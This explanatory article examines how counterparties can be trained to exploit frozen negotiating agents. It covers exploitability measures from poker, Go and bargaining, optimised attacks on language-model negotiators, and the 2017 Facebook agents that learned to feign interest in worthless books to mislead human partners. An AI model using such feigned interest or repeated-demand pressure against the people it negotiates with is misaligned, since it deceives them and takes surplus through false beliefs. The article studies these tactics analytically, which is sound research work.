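# Counterparties trained to exploit a fixed negotiating agent

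## Why a negotiating agent that never changes can be studied and beaten

An automated negotiating agent is a program that bargains for a person or firm. It makes and answers offers, and decides when to accept and when to leave. Older agents follow a formula for conceding, while newer ones run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and can haggle in ordinary prose. Some systems combine the two. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes one for freight brokerages, which act as intermediaries between shippers and trucking companies and negotiate thousands of rates a day. In this system, a formula sets every price, and the language model, if there is one, only puts the offers into words.

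A negotiating agent usually bargains by the same rules in its thousandth deal as in its first. Firms tend to like this because they know what they are running. It is also a weakness, because the other side can try a tactic, see the result, and reuse whatever worked. Below, "the target" means the unchanging agent and "the counterparty" means the other side. The worrying case is a counterparty that has used automation to repeat this process thousands of times against one target.

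### What the two sides divide

A seller and a buyer are negotiating over one good, and only the price is unsettled. Each side has a reservation value, the worst price at which it does as well as it would with no deal. For the seller this is a minimum price *s*, for the buyer a maximum price *b*, and neither can see the other's. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, any price from *s* to *b* leaves both sides no worse off than walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this range, the zone of possible agreement. If *b* is below *s*, no such price exists and both sides should walk away.

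At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. Each side's gain is its surplus. The two gains add up to *b* − *s* whatever the price, so a haggle over price alone only settles how the parties divide a fixed sum. With no deal, both get zero. (Zero does not mean that they have nowhere else to go. A seller with a standing offer of 50 from someone else simply has a reservation value of at least 50.)

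In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) optimised counterparties against language-model agents. They used a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer who valued the good at 80, so the surplus was 40 and a price of 60 would give each side 20. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a simulation of language models haggling over goods, notes that under these assumptions the midpoint is also the Nash bargaining solution, a standard theoretical benchmark for a fair division.

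A buyer who knew that the seller would go down to 40 would have little reason to pay 60. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, makes the general point that an agent that knows the other side's acceptance rule can choose the offer it likes best among those the other side would accept. Negotiators often keep the rule secret for that reason. This is easy enough for one deal but much harder over thousands of deals that all use the same rule.

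### Policies, and why most of them stand still

A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, by which an agent chooses its next message or move. The freight brokers' classic policy is a formula. The broker starts at its lowest rate and climbs towards a target rate. After a fraction *t* of the available time, it has covered *t*^(1/β) of the distance. The broker concedes at a steady pace when β is 1, mostly late when β is below 1, and mostly early when β is above 1. Nobody can write out a language model's policy as a formula like this. It consists of the model's weights (the many numbers that training adjusts), the operator's written instructions, and the software around both.

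Freezing a policy means no longer changing the agent's rule for choosing replies. In a given situation, the probability of each reply stays the same, whatever happened in earlier deals. The agent still responds to what the other side says, and if its replies involve chance, the same message may get different answers on different days.

Most deployed agents are frozen between updates because of how companies ship language models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and an updated model gets a new name. A firm that has tested its purchasing agent has good reason to want this. The same version can stay in service for more than a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date at the end of November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, fourteen months after its September 2025 version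 date. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 will not retire before November 2027.

The weights are only part of the policy. An operator can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, and Anthropic warns that changes to the software that serves a model occasionally shift its behaviour slightly. An agent that consults notes on its past deals is not strictly frozen either. So a model's life is fourteen months, but the policy of an agent built on it may well change sooner. New instructions may not, however, remove the particular habit that a counterparty has learned to exploit.

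### The conceding seller

The seller with a cost of 40 could follow a very simple policy. It opens at 75 and lowers its price by 5 each time the buyer refuses, until it reaches 40.

| Offer | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Buyer's gain if each round of delay costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 35 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 65 | 25 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10.2 |
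| 5 | 55 | 15 | 25 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 8.4 |

A buyer who values the good at 80 and knows nothing about the seller might sensibly accept at 60, which gains 20, half of the surplus. A buyer who has learned the schedule waits for the eighth offer, pays 40 and gains the whole surplus of 40, without lying or breaking any rule. The seller makes no loss but gains nothing from the sale.

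The buyer can learn the seller's whole schedule in one negotiation by refusing every offer until the price reaches 40. This is useful only because the frozen seller will drop to 40 again in every later deal. A human seller who had sold at cost three times in a row would probably get suspicious and hold out for more, and the buyer would have to start again.

Waiting usually has a cost, which the last column of the table includes. If every round of delay destroys a fixed share of the deal's value, holding out for the eighth offer is worthwhile only while that share is below one eighth. At 20% a round, the buyer does best to stop at the fourth or fifth offer, and the seller's fixed policy protects it fairly well. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the language models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark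 of 1.25, and the delay destroyed 21–34% of the best achievable surplus. Liang and Xu also found that the patience written into an agent's instructions affected how the surplus was split more than anything else they varied. That patience need not match what delay really costs the agent's owner.

Language models don't follow a schedule as regular as the one in the table, but their offers do follow patterns. Bergemann and colleagues measured the opening offers of five models and found that OpenAI's o3, when selling, opened at an average of 3.04 times its minimum price. The average doesn't show whether that ratio held steady from item to item. If it did, a buyer who had learned it could divide the opening price by three to get a decent estimate of the seller's limit before making an offer.

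### How a program finds the eighth offer

A program can discover the value of waiting without anyone explaining it. In reinforcement learning, the learner starts with a partly random policy, plays out many negotiations, and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts the policy to make moves that led to higher reward more likely. Against the conceding seller, with its own surplus as the reward, the learner at first accepts at all sorts of prices. Refusing 60 and accepting 50 gave it a surplus of 30, while accepting 60 gave it 20, so refusing 60 becomes a little more likely. Over many repetitions, the learner shifts toward accepting the lower prices further down the table.

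Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to this experiment. The opponents conceded on a fixed time schedule, and the learner was penalized if it reached no deal within 20 rounds. One neural network learned when to accept. Its reward rose as it waited longer, until it missed the deadline, received the penalty and began accepting earlier. A separate network learned what to offer. It made offers that the opponent would refuse, which used up rounds while the opponent's demands fell. Against a steadily conceding opponent, and when delay alone did not reduce the payoff, it reached a deal at about round 15 on average and earned more than 80% of the best possible payoff. Chang attributes the shortfall to the network's need to try new offers in order to improve, which conflicts with the danger of trying one too many close to the deadline.

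Chang also worked out when the learner should stop. If the deal keeps a share *d* of its value each round, and *c* measures how early the opponent concedes, the best time to stop is *t* = −1/(*c* ln *d*), or the deadline if that comes sooner. For an opponent that concedes steadily, *c* = 1, and with *d* = 0.8 the formula gives about 4.5, which matches the table.

In game theory, the best response to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. When delay is free, the best response to the conceding seller is to wait for the eighth offer. The seller's exploitability is how much more that response earns than a stated reference value, such as the 20 from an even split. Wang and colleagues optimised their counterparties in the same way, holding the target's policy fixed and searching for the counterparty policy with the highest expected surplus against it.

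An agent can be trained against an opponent that changes. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and if the copies are learning too, each has to keep adjusting to the other, which makes training harder to get right. Bergemann and colleagues, who trained small open-weight models to bargain, chose a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, partly because the same behaviour then earns the same reward throughout training, and partly because two agents that learn together can settle into degenerate play. A hostile counterparty that trains against a fixed agent has the same advantages.

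Training against a fixed agent does not guarantee a result, because the counterparty also needs a sensible reward. After training on example negotiations and then reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, those models finished within two percentage points of where they had begun on most measures. The surplus part of the reward was zero whether a model accepted a bad deal or walked away from it, so the training pushed the models towards closing deals and away from holding out for good ones.

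### Skill, luck and adaptation

A buyer who ends up paying 40 could have got there in several ways, and the price alone does not reveal which.

When a target loses money, the buyer may simply bargain well against opponents in general, rather than having studied this one. Bergemann and colleagues measured general bargaining strength with a tournament in which five models played every pairing in both roles over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in all. No model was trained against another. The o3 model took the largest average share of the surplus in both roles, 47.2% as buyer and 77.0% as seller. In cases where no price could suit both parties, the weaker GPT-4.1 as seller sold to o3 below its own minimum 11.5% of the time.

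A buyer who gets a good price from a negotiating agent may have been lucky. Suppose someone haggling with a shop's chatbot goes to answer the door and comes back to find that the price has dropped by a third. The silence may have caused the drop, or the wording of the last message, or chance variation in the agent's replies, and one observation can't show which. An optimised counterparty can tell these apart because it tries each variation repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ranked every candidate strategy by its average surplus over a number of negotiations and kept the best. There is no sharp line between the shopper and the optimised counterparty. If the shopper posts the trick on a forum and a thousand people try it and report back, together they are running a slow version of the same search.

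A bargainer adapted to one opponent may do poorly against everyone else. Suppose a second seller follows the same schedule as the first but leaves for good when a buyer refuses 60. A buyer who always waits for 40 gets nothing from this seller, while a buyer who accepts at 60 still gains 20. If delay costs the buyer nothing, waiting is better only if the buyer meets the first seller in more than half of its negotiations. That condition is easier to meet when many firms run their bargaining on the same model, or when the buyer can choose whom to approach.

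In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate human negotiators, froze one copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve another copy against it. They froze the partner because the dialogue drifted away from human language when both copies learned. This training raised the model's average score against the frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 points out of 10, while the partner's score fell from 5.5 to 4.2. Against people, the model's average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. It got slightly more out of the deals it closed, but it reached agreement in 67.3% of dialogues, down from 76.5%. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their reward-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the frozen model than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in.

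Testing against people gives only a rough measure of how specific the learning was, because people differ from a language model in so many ways. A better test adds held-out counterparties, which are opponents of the same general kind that were not used in training. Bergemann and colleagues did this with a second OpenAI model, o3-mini, and they warn that training against a single fixed opponent risks teaching strategies that work only on that opponent. They suggest using more varied training partners to avoid this problem, which matters for a general-purpose negotiator but not for a counterparty trained to profit from one particular target.

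## How exploitation is defined and measured in bargaining

The standard measure of how badly a fixed policy can lose comes from zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. Bargaining is not zero-sum, because a deal can leave both sides better off, so the measure must be adapted before it is useful there.

### The zero-sum definition

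Write *u*(π, φ) for the target's average payoff when it follows policy π and its opponent follows policy φ. In a zero-sum game the opponent's average payoff is −*u*(π, φ). The best response to π is therefore the φ that makes *u*(π, φ) as small as possible, since hurting the target and profiting from it are the same thing. The reference value is the value of the game, *v*\*, which is the average payoff that a perfect player can secure against any opponent. Exploitability is the distance between the two:

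exploitability of π = *v*\* − min over φ of *u*(π, φ)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v*\* is 0. A player that always throws rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player that throws all three equally often, at random, has an exploitability of 0.

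*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this distance over the two seats. The game's value to one seat is minus its value to the other, so the reference values cancel and the average can be calculated without solving the game first. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) defines exploitability for any game, zero-sum or not, as the sum of the players' regrets. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone.

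### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

To compute an exact best response, a program must work through every position that could arise. That is feasible for miniature poker games, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so researchers instead build or train an opponent and measure its winnings. No opponent can win more than the best response would, so the target is at least as exploitable as those winnings show. If the opponent wins nothing, the target may have no weaknesses, or the opponent may be bad at finding them.

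Lisý and Bowling (2016) built an early tool of this kind, local best response, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It plays ordinary hands against the target. After each of the target's bets, it uses the target's betting probabilities to work out how likely the target is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then picks the action that would pay best if neither player bet again in that hand.

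Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response, their method for estimating exploitability, on a target that calls every bet whatever its cards, because its true exploitability is easy to calculate. Each player has 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to be ahead. It does this on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won only about 34, because it bet everything as soon as the odds passed even, before the later cards had come. It won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, and nothing when it could only fold or call. The same target's measured exploitability therefore depended on which actions the method was allowed to take and when.

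Even this short-sighted opponent won heavily against serious programs. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three, along with older entries from the University of Alberta. All of them were far more exploitable than a player that always folds, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

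Researchers still rely on these lower bounds and mostly try to tighten them. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for two small poker games, and for larger games it describes training a fresh opponent against the frozen target for 10,000 updates. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes building three opponents by different methods and keeping whichever earns most. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained opponents won about 1.0 units a round from an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and about 0.25 from later versions. The later versions are probably harder to exploit, but an optimal opponent might win more than 0.25 from them. A successful attack is easier to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its bouts against agents from every training method tried,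 including those meant to produce robust play.

### A learned best response, from toy games to AlphaZero

Local best response depends on a poker-specific rule of thumb, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. When one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces a single-player problem that reinforcement learning can handle. Their method, approximate best response, trains a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. The network guides a search through possible continuations, and the search can query the target's policy to predict its replies.

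The method was tested in Liar's Dice and Leduc, a miniature poker game, because a program can compute exact exploitability in both. Against a player moving at random, the learned opponent found 94% of the exploitability in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc. Against players trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, it found 97% and 93%. It was also compared with an older tool, local best response, in a much larger poker game. Against a random player, the learned opponent found 99% of the exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the learned opponent found only 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response makes an assumption about the rest of the hand that happens to be true of that player.

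In Leduc poker, the learned approximation takes 150 seconds and an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so the approximation makes sense only where the exact calculation is impossible.

Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, for Go and chess, and then attacked them, using 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Go, their program found a highly effective exploit no matter how much AlphaZero searched before each move, though more search made the exploit slower to find. The exploit depended on how the software scored the final board. Their program played on until the board was nearly full. AlphaZero's network still predicted a certain win, so AlphaZero passed, which ended the game with a loss. Human players would have removed the dead stones and called it a win for AlphaZero. The exploit was real under the rules in force, but it is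 little evidence of whether AlphaZero understood Go.

In chess, the learned opponent beat an early version of AlphaZero, saved after 50,000 training updates, but failed against every version from 100,000 updates on. This failure proves little about whether the later versions could be exploited. Even with its search switched on, the chess agent could beat level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish but no higher level, so it was presumably far from unbeatable. Timbers and colleagues believe that the learned opponent had nothing to learn from because it could not win any games at first. This is less of a problem in bargaining, where a slightly better price already brings a slightly higher reward.

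### When either side can refuse

In the earlier example, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer values the good at 80. The seller can guarantee itself a gain of at least zero by refusing every price below 40. It cannot guarantee more, because the buyer can refuse every offer. The most either side can guarantee alone is therefore its no-deal value.

The table compares three sellers, each facing a buyer that knows the seller's policy and loses nothing by waiting. One version of the buyer tries to minimise the seller's gain, and the other tries to maximise its own.

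| Seller's policy | Seller's gain when the buyer minimises it | Seller's gain when the buyer maximises its own profit | Profit-maximising buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sells below 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Concedes to 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Can be talked down to 25 | −15 | −15 | 55 |

A buyer that minimises the seller's gain refuses to deal with the seller that holds out for 60. That seller then scores zero, the same as the seller that concedes everything. Such a test can therefore identify only a seller that accepts terms worse than no deal. Even that seller may be hard to identify in practice, because a learning buyer can bring its score to zero by refusing to deal, and may never find the messages that would push it lower.

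Martin and Sandholm's sum of regrets is a sound measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, but it does not measure how much one agent loses by being predictable. Suppose the seller that concedes to 40 meets a buyer that accepts nothing above 40. The buyer gains 40, which is the entire surplus, and could not do better. The seller gains nothing, but could not do better against this buyer. Neither has any regret, so the pair is in Nash equilibrium and its exploitability is zero.

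### Self-sabotage and the rationality constraint

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, study adversaries whose only reason for refusing to cooperate is to lower the other side's score. They call this self-sabotage, where an agent acts against its own interest in the game because it was trained on an objective other than its own payoff. In one of their examples, a small game, the target picks a row and the adversary picks a column. Each cell gives the target's payoff first and the adversary's second.

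| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target plays A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Target plays B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary that minimises the target's payoff plays E, and both sides then lose 1 whichever row the target chooses. The attack reveals no flaw in the target, because the target had no better choice.

Lauffer and colleagues add a rationality constraint. The adversary may still try to minimise the target's payoff, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the target could have played. C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. Against a target that always plays A, the constrained adversary plays D, and the target gets 0. The target can learn from this because it would do better by playing B some of the time.

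It is hard to impose this constraint on a neural network directly, so Lauffer and colleagues' method, rational policy gradient, adds a second network called a manipulator. The adversary trains to maximise its own payoff with the manipulator as its partner, while the manipulator learns to play so that the adversary learns behaviour that hurts the target. After training, the adversary plays the target without the manipulator.

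Lauffer and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents earn a reward for bringing coins of the same colour. An ordinary adversary reduced every target's score to zero by collecting no coins. The constrained attacks were more informative, but their results differed. One target, trained by self-play, scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one constrained attack, but only 0.16 against another, which looked for behaviour that a different agent could handle well and the target could not. The milder attack alone would have made the target look robust. In a cooking game, a constrained adversary cut a partner's score from 240 to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise around a kitchen where the partner's policy relied on everyone going clockwise. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that their training always ends in a rational policy.

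The rationality constraint is less effective in haggling than in these games. A buyer that refuses every offer is a best response to a seller that never asks for less than 80, so it meets the definition of rational, but it still reduces a sensible seller's payoff to zero.

An opponent that maximises its own profit, like the counterparties of Wang and colleagues, avoids this difficulty, because its behaviour has to earn a profit against the actual target and refusing a profitable deal earns nothing. In the small game above, this opponent would answer A with C, earning 2 and leaving the target with 3, so a profit-seeking opponent does not always harm the target. It usually does in a haggle over price alone, because the surplus to be divided is fixed. The objective leaves out a business rival that benefits when the target fails to close deals. To model such a rival, a tester would have to count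 that benefit as part of the rival's profit.

### What to measure once the opponent wants a profit

The simplest measure of exploitation is how much more the counterparty earns after optimisation than before. Both versions face the same frozen target, so the difference comes from the optimisation. However, the gain depends on how skilled the counterparty was initially, because a weak one has more room to improve. A counterparty that starts out skilled may improve little and still take most of the surplus.

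Testers can also measure the target's own payoff. In bargaining, this can reverse a ranking, though it would add nothing in a zero-sum game. In one of Wang and colleagues' games, two players divide 100, and each needs 30 to break even, so every agreement creates a total surplus of 40. The researchers optimised a separate counterparty against each of several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.

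| Target | Counterparty's surplus before optimisation | After optimisation | Target's surplus after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

GPT-5.2 resisted exploitation slightly better than Kimi-K2 when measured by the counterparty's gain, but did much worse when measured by its own surplus. The two sides' averages for Kimi-K2 add up to 40, as they should if every negotiation ended in agreement. Those for GPT-5.2 add up to only 26, which implies that about a third of its negotiations ended without a deal and that it must have lost about 20 in each of the others.

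These are averages over 20 negotiations, and for GPT-5.2 the 95% confidence interval around the counterparty's 39.10 runs from about 25 to 53. With an interval this wide, the ranking by the counterparty's gain could easily change with more data. Wang and colleagues ran those 20 negotiations separately after the search had finished, because when a search keeps the best of many candidates, the winner's score during the search is partly luck.

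A stricter test counts the deals that leave the target worse off than no deal. The tester doesn't have to decide on a fair price, because the target could have refused and got zero, but must know the target's reservation value, which is easy in an experiment and often hard in a real company. The test also misses the seller that concedes to 40, because that seller never makes a loss. Some settings require a different warning sign. Wang and colleagues also ran auctions in which both bidders valued the item at 30 and the winner paid its own bid. A losing bidder paid nothing, so it was no worse off than with no deal. They therefore flagged the auctions that the optimised bidder won while paying 5 or less.

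Exploitation can also be measured by comparing an agent's play with theory. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses auctions, markets and public-goods games simple enough for a Nash equilibrium to be calculated, and compares language models with the equilibrium and with adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and gave way to strategic pressure. The equilibrium is a useful benchmark when there is only one. Haggling can have many equilibria, including the one above in which the seller gains nothing, so the analyst has to choose among them.

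### Why a low score within a pool says little about a new opponent

The easiest test is to let existing agents play one another. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a study for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested nine variants of language models, along with some agents based on reinforcement learning or simple rules. The agents had to divide a set of items that each side valued differently.

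The study treats the choice of agent as a meta-game, in which each player picks one agent from the pool to negotiate on its behalf. The payoffs are the estimated results of the negotiations between the chosen agents. Smithline and colleagues looked for equilibria of the meta-game and measured each player's regret, which is what the player could have gained by sending a different agent from the pool. They also measured the total value the agents created and whether either side would have preferred the other's share. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the lowest exploitability and the best balance of total value and fairness.

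This is useful to a firm choosing among those agents, especially if its trading partners are choosing from the same list. But the search for a best response covered only that list. The earnings of the most successful opponent on it are a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could earn, and there is no reason to think the bound is tight. The published ranking doesn't show how o3-mini would fare against an opponent trained against it, because no such opponent was on the list.

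Adding stronger agents to the pool would not necessarily help. Timbers and colleagues pitted a nearly unexploitable Leduc player against one that was more exploitable than a player moving at random. The strong player won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. It played safely against everyone, so it did not exploit most of the weak player's mistakes. The close results among the leading poker programs were misleading for a similar reason, because none was adapted to the others' weaknesses.

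The choice of opponents also mattered in the meta-game study, where a rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. If Smithline and colleagues had left Tough out of the pool, those weaknesses might not have shown up, and o3-mini and GPT-4o may have weaknesses of their own that no agent in the pool exposed.

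## The 2017 dialogue experiment in which agents learned to feign interest

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained an agent against one particular language model, a kind of opponent missing from Smithline and colleagues' pool. They wanted a program that could negotiate with people in English, and they used the frozen model only as a practice partner, with no intention of attacking it. Other researchers still cite the experiment because the agent learned, without being programmed to, to ask for something worthless to it and give it up later.

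### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pile. The players exchange messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries differ, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, which scores zero for both.

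Lewis and colleagues chose the values at random, but made sure that every item was worth something to at least one player and that some items were worth something to both, so the two players can't both score 10. Unlike in a haggle over price, their combined score is not fixed, because a player who likes hats and a player who likes books can both do well. Having several kinds of item also allows a new bluff, in which a player who has no use for the books asks for them anyway, then "gives them up" in return for something else.

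Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, produced the training data by holding 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. Each scenario consisted of a pile of items and the two players' values for them. The workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words a turn. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 points on average.

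### From imitation to reward

The first model learned to imitate these people. It was a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. It predicted the next word, whichever player had written it, from the items, one player's values and the conversation so far. Another part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted how the players had divided the items. The model wrote fluent English but negotiated badly because it compromised too readily.

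The next step was reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of this imitation model, using a standard algorithm called REINFORCE. After each practice dialogue, the algorithm compares the agent's score with its running average. If the score is above average, every word the agent wrote becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it is below average, every word becomes less likely. For the word in position *t* of a dialogue that is *T* words long, the size of the push is proportional to

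0.95^(*T* − *t*) × (score − average score)

The agent's last words therefore get nearly full credit or blame, while a word forty places from the end gets about 13% of it. The algorithm receives no signal about which sentence won the deal, so it has to average out that uncertainty over many dialogues. Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086.

The researchers had frozen the partner to keep the language from drifting. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example of the drift in which a string of repeated "i"s meant that the bot wanted three items and would leave the rest. The reward depended only on the final split, so any code that both bots understood was good enough. A frozen partner understands only the English it learned from people, which keeps the other side's language closer to English. As a further safeguard, the researchers added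 one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. According to Kahn, they adjusted the experiment because a private language is no use for negotiating with people, though newspapers reported in 2017 that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues also gave some agents a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines itself, and calculates its score each time. It then sends the message with the highest average score.

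Planning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Against the frozen imitation model, an agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning averaged 7.3 points, while one that had only reinforcement learning averaged 7.1. The planning agent had an unusual advantage because it was predicting the replies of a model identical to itself, although it could not see that model's private values. An opponent that has a copy of its target can therefore gain a good deal by search alone.

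### The worthless books

The published example of feigned interest comes from the strongest agent, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts. It negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 and the books and ball at zero. The person valued each book at 1, and the ball and each hat at 2.

The agent first offered the ball in exchange for the hats and the four worthless books. The person refused, saying the ball was no use to them. The agent then asked for only the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted.

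| Split | Agent's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first demand: person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The deal they made: person gets the ball and the books | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A split they never discussed: person also gets one hat | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The agent lost nothing by giving up the books, but to the person it looked like a big concession because it raised the value of their offer from 2 points to 6. The person was not being candid either, since the ball was in fact worth 2 points to them. The final deal has the highest combined score of any possible split, so two honest players trying to maximise their joint score would also have chosen it. At most, the person lost the chance to hold out for one of the hats.

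Reward alone can teach an agent to feign interest. Suppose that when the agent asks only for the hats, the partner sometimes insists on having one, and the agent ends up with only 5 points. When the agent asks for the books as well, the partner usually objects to losing the books, and the agent keeps both hats. The second opening then earns more on average, so REINFORCE will make its words more likely. Rollouts will pick it whenever it also earns more in the simulated conversations. Neither method checks whether the agent has any use for what it requests.

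Reward can reinforce the tactic only if the agent sometimes tries it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the imitation model gives deceptive messages a low probability, because the people it learned from were generally honest. Such messages still appear occasionally among the drafts.

### How strong the evidence of deceit is

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but do not give a count, or say how often people or the plain imitation model did the same thing. The agent may have learned the tactic from its training data. In their announcement on Facebook's engineering blog, they describe the tactic as one that people use regularly, and 76% of the imitation model's messages in self-play were word-for-word copies of messages in the data. A count before and after reinforcement learning would have helped to show whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour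 or made a human habit more common.

It is also unclear whether feigning interest raised the agent's score. In the published example, the agent never named the books. It asked for "everything else", as any tough negotiator might at first. The person might have accepted a request for the two hats straight away. To measure the effect, someone would have to run the same negotiations with and without the false request.

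The claim about intent is even weaker. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that involves forming hypotheses about what the other side believes, and write that their agents learned it without any human design. But their training method doesn't require such hypotheses, only that some messages be followed by higher scores than others. They did not test whether the network tracked its partner's beliefs.

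Later accounts have sometimes gone further than the evidence. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the feigned interest as the system's "deceptive plan". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises this habit in research on AI scheming, which often makes claims about beliefs and goals that the findings don't support. Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, told Kahn that people keep seeing intention in behaviour that has a reasonable mechanical explanation. He was talking about the panic over the private language and a similar panic in 2026, but feigned interest has a mechanical explanation too.

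A definition based on effects avoids part of this dispute. *AI Deception* (2025), a different survey with the same main title, treats deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system, and bases its formal definition on studies of animal signalling. By that standard, the books example counts as deception if the agent gained from the person's false belief that it wanted the books. That probably happened, but nobody asked the person what they believed.

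### The same agents against people

The table shows average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero. Each pair lists the agent's score first and its partner's second.

| Agent | Against the frozen model | Agreement | Against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
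| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning and rollouts together raised the agent's average score by 2.9 points against the frozen model but lowered it by 0.1 against people. The strongest agent outscored the people it met only because their average had fallen from 5.8 to 4.2. Lewis and colleagues announced that their best agent had matched human negotiators. That is true when the agent is compared with the people it negotiated against, but both sides did worse than two people negotiating together, who averaged 6.0 each.

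Most of the damage came from failed negotiations. When the strongest agent reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 and the person 7.1. When it reached a deal with the frozen model, it averaged 8.8 and the model 4.5. People probably got better deals than the model partly because they turned down the worst offers.

The agents became more stubborn as their scores rose. The strongest agent's dialogues with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. The frozen model was vulnerable to repeated demands because it produced whatever a person in the data would probably have said next, and people in the data usually ended up agreeing. If the model accepts a given demand 30% of the time, for example, an agent that makes the demand five times succeeds 83% of the time, provided that the model doesn't harden its position in between. Agents lost no points for prolonging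 a dialogue by repeating demands.

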